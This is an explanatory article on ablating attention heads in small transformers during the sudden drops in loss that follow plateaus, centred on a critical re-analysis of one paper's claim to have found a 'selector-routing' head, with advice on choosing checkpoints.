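# Ablating attention heads during a training transition to find which ones route information in small algorithmic tasks

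## Attention heads, plateaus and sudden drops in loss

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, uses attention heads to copy information from one place in the input to another. To find out what a head does, researchers ablate it. They remove its output, run the rest of the model as before, and measure how much worse the predictions get.

Small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, such as adding numbers, looking up an answer or repeating a pattern, often make no visible progress for thousands of steps and then learn the task in a short burst. Ablation is especially appealing during this burst, because if one head carries the information behind it, removing that head should hurt performance a lot. Removing some head usually does, but it is harder to tell what this proves, and even stating the problem requires a few technical concepts.

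### Loss and nats

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and may be single digits or letters in an algorithmic task. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to increase the probability of the correct one by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over many predictions. The loss is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

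Suppose ten candidates remain for the next token and the model cannot choose among them. Each gets a probability of 1/10, so the loss is ln 10 = 2.30 nats. With two candidates, the loss is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and with all the probability on the right answer, it is zero. Each extra nat of loss divides the typical probability of the right answer by about 2.7.

### What a head does

The model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at every position. It starts as a vector for the token, and each layer reads from it and adds a result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing and is the only way layers communicate. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions. So if a token early in the input affects the prediction at the end, its information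 must have passed through at least one head. Studying routing, meaning how information gets from where it appears to where the model uses it, therefore requires studying heads.

A head works in two steps. It first computes how much weight to give each position so far. One weight matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and another turns the vector at each position so far into a key. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. A softmax then turns the scores into the head's attention pattern, a set of positive weights that add up to one.

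To determine what the head copies, a third matrix turns the vector at each position into a value. The head averages these values using the attention weights, and a fourth matrix, the output weights, maps the average back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. A head can attend to the right position and copy useless information from it, so a picture of the attention pattern is weak evidence of what the head does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) classes such pictures as correlational, good for generating hypotheses that ablation or a similar method must then test.

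A layer has several heads running in parallel. The original description of the transformer stacks their results into one long vector and multiplies it by one big output matrix, which makes the heads look hopelessly entangled. They aren't. Cut the big matrix into blocks, one per head, and the same product becomes a sum. For a layer with four heads:

x′ = x + o₁ + o₂ + o₃ + o₄

Here x is the residual stream before the attention layer, x′ is the stream after it, and each o is the output of one head. Removing head 3 means dropping o₃, which leaves the other three head outputs unchanged because heads in the same layer do not take each other's output as input. This makes removing a single head a well-defined operation. But later layers take x′ as input, so dropping o₃ changes what they compute, and the effects of several heads on the final loss need not add up.

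### Plateaus and transitions

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one head on a small arithmetic task. Given a list of 16 numbers, the model has to output the first number and then the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss stayed high for a while (the plateau) and then dropped steeply to its optimum (the transition). During the plateau the model already got the first output right, which only requires copying, but failed on the sums. Models trained on other tasks, including multi-digit addition, learned similar partial solutions. The share of attention on the correct positions also climbed noticeably during the plateau, while the loss barely moved.

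The height of a plateau can show which partial solution the model has reached. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, gave two-layer transformers two labelled images and asked for the label of a third, which belonged to the same class as one of the two. The loss stalled at ln 2, with 50% accuracy, whereas guessing among all five labels would have given 20%. So the model was splitting its probability evenly between the two labels shown. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, built a task in which K answers fit each input and an extra token, the selector, determines which one is right. For values of K from 3 to 36, the plateau was at 1.01 ± 0.02 times ln K, almost exactly the loss expected from a model that ignores the selector.

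Tasks like these are well suited to studying routing because the experimenter knows in advance which piece of information the model is not using during the plateau, where it is in the input, and how much using it would lower the loss, in nats.

Loss can plateau and then drop suddenly even when no attention head has learned anything. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes training runs that connect images to a language model whose attention weights stay frozen. The loss drifted from about 0.95 down to 0.80 and then fell to between 0.16 and 0.18, passing 0.5 within 40 to 50 steps of leaving the plateau. The paper attributes the plateau to the projector, the trainable part that converts images into the model's input format, which had not yet learned a format that the frozen model could use.

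### Induction heads

The standard example of a head that does change during training is the induction head. If "Curie" followed "Marie" earlier in a text, it will probably follow the next "Marie" too, and an induction head makes that prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by two properties on repeated random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises that token's score as the next prediction.

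An induction head cannot complete the pattern A B … A with B on its own. As Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, B and the second A have nothing in common at the start, so a query from the second A has nothing to match at B. A previous-token head in an earlier layer fixes this by copying the identity of A one step forward, into the residual stream at B, which marks B as the token that followed A. The induction head in the later layer matches the second A against that mark, attends to B, and copies B's identity to the current position.

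Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, in a narrow window early in the training of language models with more than one layer. In the same window, the models became much better at using their context: the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th grew from under 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4. One-layer models showed neither change. The researchers then altered the architecture so that each position's key could include the key of the position before it, which is information a previous-token head would otherwise supply. With that alteration, one-layer models made the jump too. This is better evidence that induction heads cause the improvement than the coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the effect follow.

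Muşat and colleagues reduced the mechanism to two layers with one head each and three parameters that grow during the drop in loss. One parameter makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the right label, and the third outputs that label. When they trained only these three parameters, the loss curve looked nearly the same, and the drop came slightly sooner.

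In larger models, the set of induction heads can change during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit were detectable within the first 0.3 to 2% of training. But many of the other early induction heads faded later while new ones joined, and of all the heads in the early or final set, only about a third were in both. A head that stands out during the transition may therefore have a different function, or none, by the end of training.

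### Where head ablation came from

The practice of ablating attention heads started in 2019, when two groups asked whether translation models needed all their heads. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) multiplied each term of the per-head sum by 1 or 0 to turn heads off one at a time. In the encoder of a large English-to-French model, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and for 4 of those 8, removal improved the translations.

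In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) continued training the encoder with an adjustable gate on each head and a penalty for every gate left open. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, the usual score for translation quality, by 0.15 points. The last heads removed were those with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject.

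These two results use different notions of importance, a distinction that *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) draws out. Michel and colleagues held all the other heads fixed, while Voita and colleagues let them adapt. A head could easily be important in one sense and dispensable in the other. Ablation at a training checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) leaves the rest of the model fixed, so the result describes the model as it was at that step.

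Michel and colleagues also repeated their pruning at every epoch (one pass through the data) of a smaller model's training. In the first two epochs, the heads were about equally important. From the tenth onward, they could remove up to 40% of the heads while the model kept 85 to 90% of its score.

Olsson and colleagues applied ablation to a sudden transition in training. They saved 200 snapshots of each of their small models and zeroed each head's contribution in turn. They compared this to a knockout experiment in genetics, where biologists disable one gene to learn what it does. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the improvement from context depended on induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training.

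### The loss increase

For a head h and a training step t, the loss increase is

ΔL(h, t) = L(t, with h ablated) − L(t)

where L(t) is the loss of the intact model at step t, and both terms use the same weights and the same test inputs. Say that on a ten-candidate task, halfway down the drop, the intact model has a loss of 1.20 nats, and without head h the loss is 2.10. Then ΔL is 0.90 nats. In terms of probability, the typical weight on the right answer has gone from 0.30 to 0.12.

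ΔL can also be negative, meaning ablating the head lowered the loss, as when some removals improved the translations. Its value also depends on what replaces the head's output, which could be zeros, an average, or the head's output on some other input.

### What a large loss increase could mean

A researcher who ablates a head mid-transition and finds a large ΔL could make at least three different claims about the result, and it is easy to move from the weakest to the strongest without noticing.

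The weakest claim an ablation can support is that the head matters, meaning that the model predicts worse without it at this checkpoint. A large increase in loss (ΔL) shows this more or less by definition, provided the test set is big enough. It does not show that the head was doing anything meaningful, because, as Olsson and colleagues note, removing a head can shift the inputs of a later layer and disrupt its neurons even if the head had no real role. Inferring from a small ΔL that a head does nothing meaningful is no safer. Singh and colleagues could remove any second-layer head except the strongest with virtually no loss of accuracy, although several of those heads performed well as the only one left in their layer.

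The stronger claim that a head matters for this task in particular requires a comparison, because some heads matter for nearly everything. When Michel and colleagues repeated their head removals on text from a different domain, the effects on the two datasets correlated at above 0.5, and the most important heads tended to be the same. A small model trained on only one task has no second task to compare with, so the comparison has to be between parts of that task. In the pair-sum problem, for instance, one could check whether removing a head makes the sums wrong but leaves the first output, which needs only copying, correct.

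The strongest claim is that the head routes this piece of information, and the size of ΔL is the wrong kind of evidence for it. In the induction circuit, removing the previous-token head leaves the induction head with no mark to match, so it cannot find B. If the induction head is removed instead, B's identity never reaches the position where the model needs it. Either ablation destroys the ability, so both heads should show a large ΔL, even though the previous-token head moves A's identity one step forward and only the induction head moves B's. A ranking by loss increase would put both near the top without showing which one carries what. Sahasrabudhe made this strongest kind of claim by zeroing heads in mid-transition and naming the one with the largest loss increase the "selector-routing" head.

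## A worked example: which head carries the selector?

The evidence for the name "selector-routing head" is one table of ablations. Sahasrabudhe zeroed each head of a small transformer before, during and after its drop in loss, and the same head ranked first each time. The table is short enough to check by hand, and its numbers support the name less strongly than the ranking suggests.

### The task

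Each example starts with a six-character base string, B, drawn from an alphabet of 36 letters and digits. Every base string has K possible targets of four characters each, and a two-character selector, z, picks out one of them. For instance, when K = 10, the string "k3x9a0" has ten targets, which might include "7bq2" for one selector and "m0td" for another. The model reads a start marker, then B, a separator, z and a second separator, and then writes the target one character at a time.

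The loss plateaus at ln K, which is 2.30 nats for K = 10 and 3.00 nats for K = 20. No model that ignores z can get below this loss, so any improvement after the plateau comes from using z.

Like z, the six characters of B come before the target in the input, so the model can use them only if attention heads carry them forward. A head that carries part of B will look important when ablated, even if it does not carry the selector.

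The transformer has four layers of four heads each, and its residual stream holds 128 numbers per position. Sahasrabudhe reports about 600,000 parameters, but the layer sizes in the paper give a total closer to 790,000. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so L0H3 is the fourth head of the first layer.

### The plateau and the drop

Every run with more than one candidate reached its plateau within a few hundred steps. The length of the plateau did not depend on the number of candidates, K. With 10,000 training examples in total, the drop came at about step 1,600 whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it came at about step 3,950 regardless of K. The format of the selector also had little effect. At K = 10, selectors of one to four characters gave plateaus between 2.32 and 2.39 nats and drops between steps 1,450 and 1,850.

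Sahasrabudhe also trained a two-layer linear network on the same data, and its loss stayed at ln K for all 30,000 steps. He argues that a linear model can learn which targets go with B, but that picking the right one requires a nonlinear combination of B and the selector z. So the transformer has to learn to route z to the position where it writes the target, and then to combine it with B, which is a separate step from routing.

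He describes the plateau as a saddle, a region where the loss slopes downward in some direction, but very gently compared with its curvature in others. Raising the learning rate about sevenfold lengthened the wait from 2,100 steps to 7,550. If the model were stuck in a local minimum, one would expect a higher learning rate to shorten the wait by helping it escape.

The loss dropped for all the base strings together. Sahasrabudhe dates the drop to the first step at which the loss is below half of ln K, and calls the number of steps up to that point the waiting time. He sampled 200 base strings and counted those for which the model got at least 80% of the K targets right. Halfway through the waiting time, no strings met this threshold at K = 10 or K = 20. At one and a half times the waiting time, 99% met it at K = 10 and 87% at K = 20.

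The most informative checkpoint is the one in between, just before the K = 20 loss crossed the halfway mark. The model got 50.8% of the targets right, but only 1.5% of the base strings had passed the 80% threshold. If it had been learning the strings one by one, nearly half of them would have been finished by then. Something used by all the strings must therefore have been improving. It could be a head that carries z for every string, or a later layer that is learning to combine z with B.

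### Shuffling the selector

One of the paper's tests shows whether the model uses the selector without removing any head. At each evaluation, Sahasrabudhe ran the model twice on the same batch, the second time with the selectors shuffled among the examples. Each example kept its own B and its own target but usually got the wrong selector. The z-shuffle gap is the resulting difference in loss:

z-shuffle gap = L(selectors shuffled) − L(selectors in place)

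While the model does not use z, shuffling has no effect and the gap is zero. Sahasrabudhe counts the gap as open once it exceeds 0.1 nats at three evaluations in a row. For every K, the gap opened well before the drop, by 52% of the waiting time on average. He concludes that the model begins using the selector during the plateau, before the change is visible in the loss.

The choice of thresholds accounts for part of that lead. A shuffled selector carries no information about the target, so no model can average a loss below ln K on shuffled batches. The gap is therefore always at least ln K minus the ordinary loss. At K = 20, when the ordinary loss reaches half of ln K, the gap must be at least 1.50 nats, which is fifteen times the threshold for calling it open, so the gap would cross its threshold first even if it grew exactly as fast as the loss fell.

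The accuracy figures are better evidence of early use because they involve no threshold. A model that ignores z gives the same answer for all K selectors, so it gets at most one target in K right. Halfway through the waiting time, accuracy was 15.4% for K = 10 and 8.3% for K = 20, above the respective limits of 10% and 5%. The model was therefore using the selector a little by then.

The size of the lead is less certain. For K = 20, Sahasrabudhe reports that the gap opens at about step 2,750 and the loss drops at about step 8,700. Elsewhere in the paper, the K = 20 drop comes at step 3,950 in one table and step 3,200 in two others. The lead is 68%, 30% or 14% of the waiting time, depending on which step is used for the drop. The 8,700 figure is close to the 8,750 steps listed for K = 36, so it may come from the wrong row.

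And the gap is a property of the whole model. It shows that information from z reaches the output, by whatever path.

### Zeroing each head

To find the path, Sahasrabudhe zeroed the output of each of the 16 heads, one at a time, at three checkpoints, one before the transition, one in the middle of it and one after it. The table gives the resulting increase in loss, in nats, for the four heads of the first layer. A dash means he did not list that head for that checkpoint.

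| Head zeroed | K = 10, before | K = 10, during | K = 10, after | K = 20, before | K = 20, during | K = 20, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H3 | 0.019 | 1.41 | 3.65 | 0.022 | 1.72 | 3.69 |
| L0H0 | – | 1.30 | 3.13 | 0.015 | 1.07 | 3.61 |
| L0H2 | – | 1.28 | 3.37 | – | 1.05 | 3.41 |
| L0H1 | 0.012 | 1.27 | 3.36 | – | 1.03 | 3.28 |

During the transition, heads in the second layer cost only 0.1 to 0.14 nats each.

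Sahasrabudhe states his interpretation more strongly in some places than in others. In the appendix that holds the table, he writes that the mid-transition figures are "consistent with" L0H3 being the first head to specialise in routing the selector. In the main text, he writes that ablation "identifies" it as the critical selector-routing component. In the abstract, he writes that a selector-routing head assembles during the plateau and leads the drop by about 50% of the waiting time. The 50% figure comes from the z-shuffle gap, which does not measure the role of any particular head. In the only ablation from before the transition, removing L0H3 raised the loss by about 0.02 nats.

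He also cautions that zeroing a head gives the later layers an input unlike any they received during training, and he leaves less disruptive replacements, such as the head's average output, to future work.

### How far L0H3 stands out

At K = 20, ablating L0H3 in mid-transition raises the loss by 1.72 nats, 1.6 times the 1.07 nats from ablating the head with the next-largest effect. At K = 10, the increases are 1.41 and 1.30 nats, a ratio of 1.08. Anyone who saw only the K = 10 results would probably conclude that all four first-layer heads matter about equally.

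Zeroing any one of the other three heads raises the loss by a similar amount, with the three increases within 0.03 nats of each other at K = 10 and within 0.04 at K = 20. A natural explanation is that zeroing any first-layer head does about the same general damage, since all the later layers read the result, and that L0H3 does something extra. Subtracting the average increase for the other three heads from the increase for L0H3 leaves 0.13 nats at K = 10 and 0.67 at K = 20. Full use of the selector lowers the loss by 2.30 and 3.00 nats, so at K = 10 very little of the evidence is specific to L0H3. This subtraction assumes that the other three heads carry none of the selector, which nobody has checked. A proper matched control would need more heads than one layer of this model has.

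By the end of training, L0H3's lead has nearly disappeared at K = 20 as well. Ablating L0H3 raises the loss by 3.69 nats, and ablating L0H0 raises it by 3.61. This doesn't count against the claim, which is about which head specialises first. But the size of the margin depends on when it is measured, and the "during" checkpoints for K = 10 and K = 20 may not come from equivalent points in the drop. The larger margin at K = 20 could reflect the larger K, a larger dataset or just the timing of the checkpoint.

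### Two runs from the same seed

L0H3 comes first at both values of K, but this is a weaker replication than it would be with different random seeds. The paper's results come from a single seed, 42, unless otherwise noted, and there is no such note for the ablations. The seed normally fixes the initial weights, so if the two models started from the same weights, L0H3 could have had the same initial advantage in both.

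Singh and colleagues saw something similar in their two-layer models. They trained the network repeatedly from the same initial weights, each time with only one second-layer head active. The head that learned fastest on its own also became the strongest when all eight trained together. They suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss, with the starting weights giving one of them an advantage.

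The head that ends up carrying the selector usually differs between seeds. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares runs of one small architecture trained from different seeds. Every run developed an induction head in the second layer, but it was head 0 in one run and head 6 in another, while a third run had two, heads 1 and 3. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports a similar pattern for heads that attend to the previous token in language models. These heads consistently appeared at around step 1,000, but their locations in the network varied considerably between seeds of the same model.

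So head numbers are arbitrary labels, and a replication should test whether some first-layer head, whichever it is, clearly stands out from the others in mid-transition across perhaps ten seeds. It should not look for agreement on head 3, since even with independent starting weights, the same one of four equal heads would rank first in both runs a quarter of the time. Sahasrabudhe did run three seeds in another experiment, but only to measure waiting times, which had a standard deviation between 22% and 71% of the mean.

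### Costs above ln K

The selector's known value also provides a check on the size of the loss increase. Suppose that zeroing a head hid the selector from a fully trained model and did nothing else. If the model then spread its probability evenly over the K candidates, its loss would return to the plateau, so the increase would be at most ln K.

This comparison works only if the table and the plateau use the same loss. A target has four characters, so its loss could be the sum or the average of the four character losses. The plateau is at ln K if the loss is the sum, and at a quarter of that if it is the average (0.58 nats for K = 10 and 0.75 for K = 20). The paper does not state which one the ablation table uses. The sum is more likely because the paper defines the z-shuffle gap with a loss per example, and the arithmetic below assumes the sum. If the table uses averages, the limit is a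 quarter as high, and the increases in loss from ablation exceed it by even more.

After the transition, zeroing any one head in the first layer raises the loss by more than the limit. The increase is 3.13 to 3.65 nats at K = 10, where the limit is 2.30, and 3.28 to 3.69 nats at K = 20, where the limit is 3.00. With any of these heads zeroed, the model does worse than one that never learned to use the selector.

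This could happen in two ways, and we can't tell them apart from the table. The zeroed head may have a second function, carrying part of B, so that without it the model can no longer identify the K targets to choose among. Or the later layers, given an input they have never seen, may put most of their probability on a wrong target, which gives a far higher loss than an even guess. The damage would then be largely an artefact of using zeros. In either case, the 3.69-nat figure does not measure how much selector information L0H3 carries.

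The figures from before the transition are puzzling for a related reason. A model on the plateau already uses B to narrow the answer down to K candidates. At step 500 of the K = 10 run, the model got 11.8% of the targets right, which it could not have done by ignoring B and guessing among thousands of targets. So the characters of B were passing through attention heads by then, yet removing any single head raised the loss by no more than 0.022 nats.

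Several heads may have carried B at once, so that the model could do without any one of them. Or the checkpoint may come from the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about B, which would make it a poor baseline for the plateau. The paper does not say which step the checkpoint comes from. If several heads did carry B, the "before" columns are a clear case of single-head ablation failing to detect information that heads are moving, and several heads could have carried the selector in the same way.

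### Where the mid-transition losses land

The same check could be applied to the mid-transition figures if the intact model's loss were known. Sahasrabudhe gives neither that loss nor the checkpoint's step. The step must fall within the drop, which he estimates runs from about step 1,400 to 2,400 at K = 10 and from 3,500 to 5,200 at K = 20. The loss changes a great deal over those intervals.

Assume, then, that the intact loss was exactly half of ln K, the point he uses to date the drop. The following losses are calculated on that assumption and are not measurements:

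| Head zeroed | Loss at K = 10 (plateau 2.30) | Loss at K = 20 (plateau 3.00) |
|---|---|---|
| None (assumed) | 1.15 | 1.50 |
| L0H3 | 2.56 | 3.22 |
| L0H0 | 2.45 | 2.57 |
| L0H2 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| L0H1 | 2.42 | 2.53 |

At K = 20, the ablation appears to support the selector-routing reading. Zeroing L0H3 erases all of the model's improvement since the plateau and leaves the loss slightly above it, while zeroing any one of the other three heads preserves about 30% of the improvement. At K = 10 the contrast disappears, because zeroing any one of the four heads pushes the loss above the plateau.

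This result depends on the assumed intact loss. At K = 20, L0H3 is the only head whose removal pushes the loss above the plateau if the intact loss was between 1.28 and 1.93 nats, a fairly wide range. At K = 10, the range is only 0.89 to 1.00 nats, and a checkpoint is unlikely to fall inside it. The K = 20 run is therefore moderate evidence that L0H3 mattered more than its neighbours for using the selector, while the K = 10 run provides almost none.

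Much of this uncertainty would be easy to remove. The paper links to a public repository for its code, data-generation scripts and trained checkpoints, and a model of this size is quick to retrain if the checkpoints from the drop are missing. The first step would be to record the intact model's loss next to every ablation.

The second would combine the paper's two tests by zeroing a head and then measuring the z-shuffle gap of the remaining model. If the model depends on L0H3 for the selector, the gap should close when L0H3 is zeroed, because the model's predictions would no longer depend on z. If L0H0 does something else, zeroing it should leave the gap open. A closed gap would still not prove that the selector itself passes through L0H3, since the head might only help a later head find it. Testing that would require replacing the head's output with its output for the same B and a different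 selector, and checking whether the model switches to the other target.

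## Choosing the checkpoints at which to remove a head

Sahasrabudhe labels his checkpoints "before", "during" and "after". These labels don't show whether his two mid-transition checkpoints are comparable. It is safer to define the stages of a transition numerically and to save enough checkpoints that several fall inside the drop.

### Dating the drop

A simple measure of progress is the fraction of the drop that the model has completed by step t:

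p(t) = (L₀ − L(t)) / (L₀ − L₁)

Here L₀ is the loss on the plateau and L₁ is the loss at the end of training, so p runs from 0 to 1. One could call p = 0.1 the onset and p = 0.5 the midpoint. On a ten-candidate task with a plateau at 2.30 nats and a final loss near zero, the model reaches the onset at 2.07 nats and the midpoint at 1.15.

These cut-offs are conventions, so checking whether the results hold under different ones is worthwhile. Sahasrabudhe, who used the midpoint, tried thresholds from 30% to 70% of ln K, and the exponent relating waiting time to dataset size changed by less than 0.1.

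Onset needs more care, because the loss is noisy and a single batch can push it below a threshold close to the plateau. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) studies an alternative to backpropagation, but its rule for identifying onset would work here too. A stretch of training counts as a plateau if the smoothed loss stays within 3% of the loss of a constant prediction for at least 50 steps. Learning starts when the loss falls below 90% of the constant-prediction loss and stays there for 50 steps.

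Whether a checkpoint is "mid-transition" also depends on which quantity is changing. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated the same heads at step 800, which it describes as the middle of the transition, and at step 4,000, when training was complete. But accuracy on its test task was already about 98% at step 800 and had fallen to 84% by step 4,000, so step 800 was not the middle of a rise in that accuracy.

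### How many checkpoints to save

Olsson and colleagues took snapshots of their small models much more often than of their larger ones. The small models trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, with a snapshot every 50 steps. Their transition took place between roughly 1 and 3 billion tokens, so about 40 snapshots fell inside it. The larger models had only 14 or 15 snapshots, each at double the step number of the one before. Their transition ran from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and for most of them that window contains a single snapshot, at about 4.3 billion. The researchers caution that a coincidence between two changes is weaker evidence when the series has only 15 points.

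Doubling the interval between checkpoints works well for the first steps of training, when a lot changes quickly, but poorly for a drop that comes after a long plateau.

Saving checkpoints of a small algorithmic model often takes very little storage or compute. A model the size of Sahasrabudhe's takes up about 3 megabytes. His K = 10 drop lasts about 1,000 steps, so a checkpoint every 50 steps gives around 20 of them, and zeroing each of the 16 heads at each checkpoint takes about 320 extra evaluations. Since it isn't known in advance when the drop will happen, one can keep the latest few dozen checkpoints in a rolling buffer and stop discarding them once the loss crosses the onset threshold. Rerunning the same seed with more frequent checkpoints also works if the training code is deterministic.

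### Lining up runs that drop at different times

Waiting times vary a lot between seeds. Suppose they average 1,600 steps with a standard deviation of 40% of that, which is within the range Sahasrabudhe found. The loss might then drop around step 1,000 in one run and around step 2,200 in another. At step 1,600, the first run would probably have finished its drop while the second was still on the plateau. Averaging the increases in loss from removing a head at that step would mix two stages, and averaging at every step could give a smooth curve that neither run followed. Comparing both runs at p = 0.5 avoids this.

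Runs can also agree on timing for reasons that have little to do with the heads. *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) traced three seeds, replacing each head separately with its average output over a batch. The most important head differed between seeds, as in other models, but in all three, ablating a head first lowered accuracy by at least three percentage points at step 1,200. Measurements were 300 steps apart, so the drop could have reached that size at any point between steps 900 and 1,200. The training schedule may have caused the shared timing, since in all three runs it faded out a bias built into the model by about step 1,050.

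### Before the drop, there is little to lose

On the plateau, the model uses little or none of the missing information, so removing the head that will later carry it can hardly raise the loss. At step t, losing the new ability completely would raise the loss by L₀ − L(t), the improvement so far. On the ten-candidate task, that increase is 0.23 nats at onset and 1.15 nats at the midpoint.

In an early demonstration, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a transformer with four layers of eight heads to complete 7 × 7 matrices that had about 30% of their entries missing. Every matrix had rank 2, meaning that all its rows were combinations of the same two rows, so the visible entries constrained the missing ones. The model's mean squared error dropped sharply around step 15,000.

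At step 4,000, the model copied the visible entries and put roughly zero everywhere else. The way the researchers generated the matrices gives the entries a variance of 2/9, so predicting zero for every missing entry should give an error of about 0.222. The measured error on missing entries was 0.2236.

They then forced every head to attend evenly to all 49 positions. At step 4,000, the error on missing entries was 0.2236 with or without this intervention. At step 50,000, the end of training, the intervention raised the error from 0.0128 to 0.2183, which undoes about 97% of the improvement since the plateau. Anyone who had tested only the early checkpoint might have concluded that attention is irrelevant to matrix completion, although the model eventually relies on it to solve the task.

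In a second test, Gopalani and colleagues transplanted the key, query and value weights from the end of training into the step-4,000 model. The error on missing entries stayed at 0.2246, so the earlier model could not use weights that worked in the finished one. Part of a network can therefore be ready before the rest can use it. Ablating that part at that point would show no effect, so a null result on the plateau is not evidence that a head is unfinished.

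The transplant may have failed because attention weights are tuned to their input vectors, including the positional embeddings, which mark where in the matrix each entry sits. In this model, the positional embeddings clustered by column only after the drop, from about step 20,000, so the transplanted heads probably had no usable signal for which column an entry was in. The token embeddings, which represent the entries' values, were already close to their final arrangement before the drop.

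Changes during the plateau are visible only in measurements that can move while the loss is flat, such as the z-shuffle gap or the share of attention on the correct positions, which Gopalani and Hu tracked. These measurements can show changes that prepare for the transition, but they can't show that the loss depends on any particular head yet.

### During and after the drop

Heads may also be hard to tell apart at the start of a drop. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) found that all the heads first converged on the positions that mattered most statistically, and specialised in different patterns only later. While several heads are copying the same information, removing one has little effect, and the ranking among them is mostly noise. Differences are more likely to show at the midpoint than at the onset, but this is not certain, so it is worth testing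 several checkpoints on either side of the midpoint.

The opposite problem arises long after the drop, when ablations can make most of the network look essential to an ability that a few heads may have started. By then the later layers have had thousands of steps to adapt to each head's output, and many ablations do serious damage. Gopalani and colleagues sorted most heads of their finished model into five groups by attention pattern and forced each group in turn to attend evenly. The mildest ablation multiplied the total error by 1.8, and the most severe multiplied it by 13. But the same treatment of five heads, most of them without a recognisable pattern, raised the error on missing entries only from 0.0143 to 0.0158.

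### Removing heads throughout training

When Olsson and colleagues ablated heads across their 200 snapshots, they kept the later heads' attention patterns as they were in the intact model. They used the same 10,000 test examples at every snapshot, so any change in a head's effect between snapshots came from the weights.

Because ΔL is an average, it can't show which predictions got worse, so they also recorded each model's loss on 10,000 individual tokens at the start and end of the transition. The difference between the two lists of losses, scaled to length one, is a vector describing what the transition changed. Ablating a head gives another list of changes in loss, and its dot product with that vector measures how far the ablation follows or reverses the transition.

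For example, suppose there are only two tokens, and the transition lowers the loss on the first by 2 nats and does not change the loss on the second. The vector is (−1, 0). If ablating one head raises the loss on the first token by 1 nat, the dot product is −1, and the ablation has partly undone the transition. If ablating another head raises the loss on the second token by 1 nat, the dot product is 0. The average ΔL is 0.5 nats for both heads. Olsson and colleagues found negative dot products for induction heads, as one would expect if those heads cause the change.

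Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, followed individual heads through the training of Pythia-14M, a small language model with 154 public checkpoints. They studied ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means one thing in "marinated lamb" and another in "friendly lamb". People had rated how related two uses of a word were, and the study measured how much of the variation in those ratings (R²) the distance between the model's vectors for the two uses could explain. R² rose sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000, and by then it was close to its final value of 0.15.

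As R² rose, two heads in the third layer attended increasingly from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. Rivière and Trott call these target heads (3,1) and (3,2), counting from one. They used the layer's other two heads, (3,3) and (3,4), as controls. At every checkpoint from step 1, they disabled the target heads individually and together, and did the same with the controls.

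They disabled heads in two ways, both of which left the heads in place but disrupted where they attended. One method set the query and key weights to zero, so that the attention scores no longer depended on the words. The other reset those weights to their values at step 1, which provides a check because the reset changes nothing at step 1 itself. Averaged over training, disabling the target heads lowered R² by about 0.03 more than disabling the control heads when the weights were zeroed, and by about 0.05 more when they were reset. These effects are large relative to the final R² of 0.15.

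The gap between targets and controls opened at about step 1,000. The previous public checkpoint is at step 512, so the onset could be anywhere in between. After that, disabling one target head, (3,1), hurt performance at first, and disabling the other, (3,2), hurt it later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". A researcher with only one checkpoint would have picked (3,1) or (3,2) as the important head, depending on whether the checkpoint was early or late.

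It is less certain that the second head took over the first one's job, although the name implies it. When Rivière and Trott inserted words between the adjective and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", (3,1) still attended to "friendly", while (3,2) attended mostly to the word directly before "lamb". The later head may have been doing something simpler, attending to the previous word, which was the adjective in the original sentences. They also looked at nine other seeds of the model and found the sharpest changes in attention between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all of them, though the most attentive head was not always in the same layer. They did not repeat the ablations on those seeds, so the evidence for the handover comes from one training run.

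Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, saw similar turnover in larger models of the same family. One task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, head (4,6) began copying the right name to the end of the sentence after about 4 billion tokens of training, and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. On another task, picking a later year, head (5,9) weakened near the end of training just as (11,0) began to perform the same function. Performance on the tasks held steady during these changes.

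The method for completing the name also stayed the same. For each step, Tigges and colleagues divided the damage from disabling the heads that perform it by the damage from disabling every component that could have affected the result. These ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer, and they did not shift dramatically after the circuit formed. Because each ratio covers all the heads with a given function, it stays high when one head replaces another. A falling ΔL for one head is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed its method.

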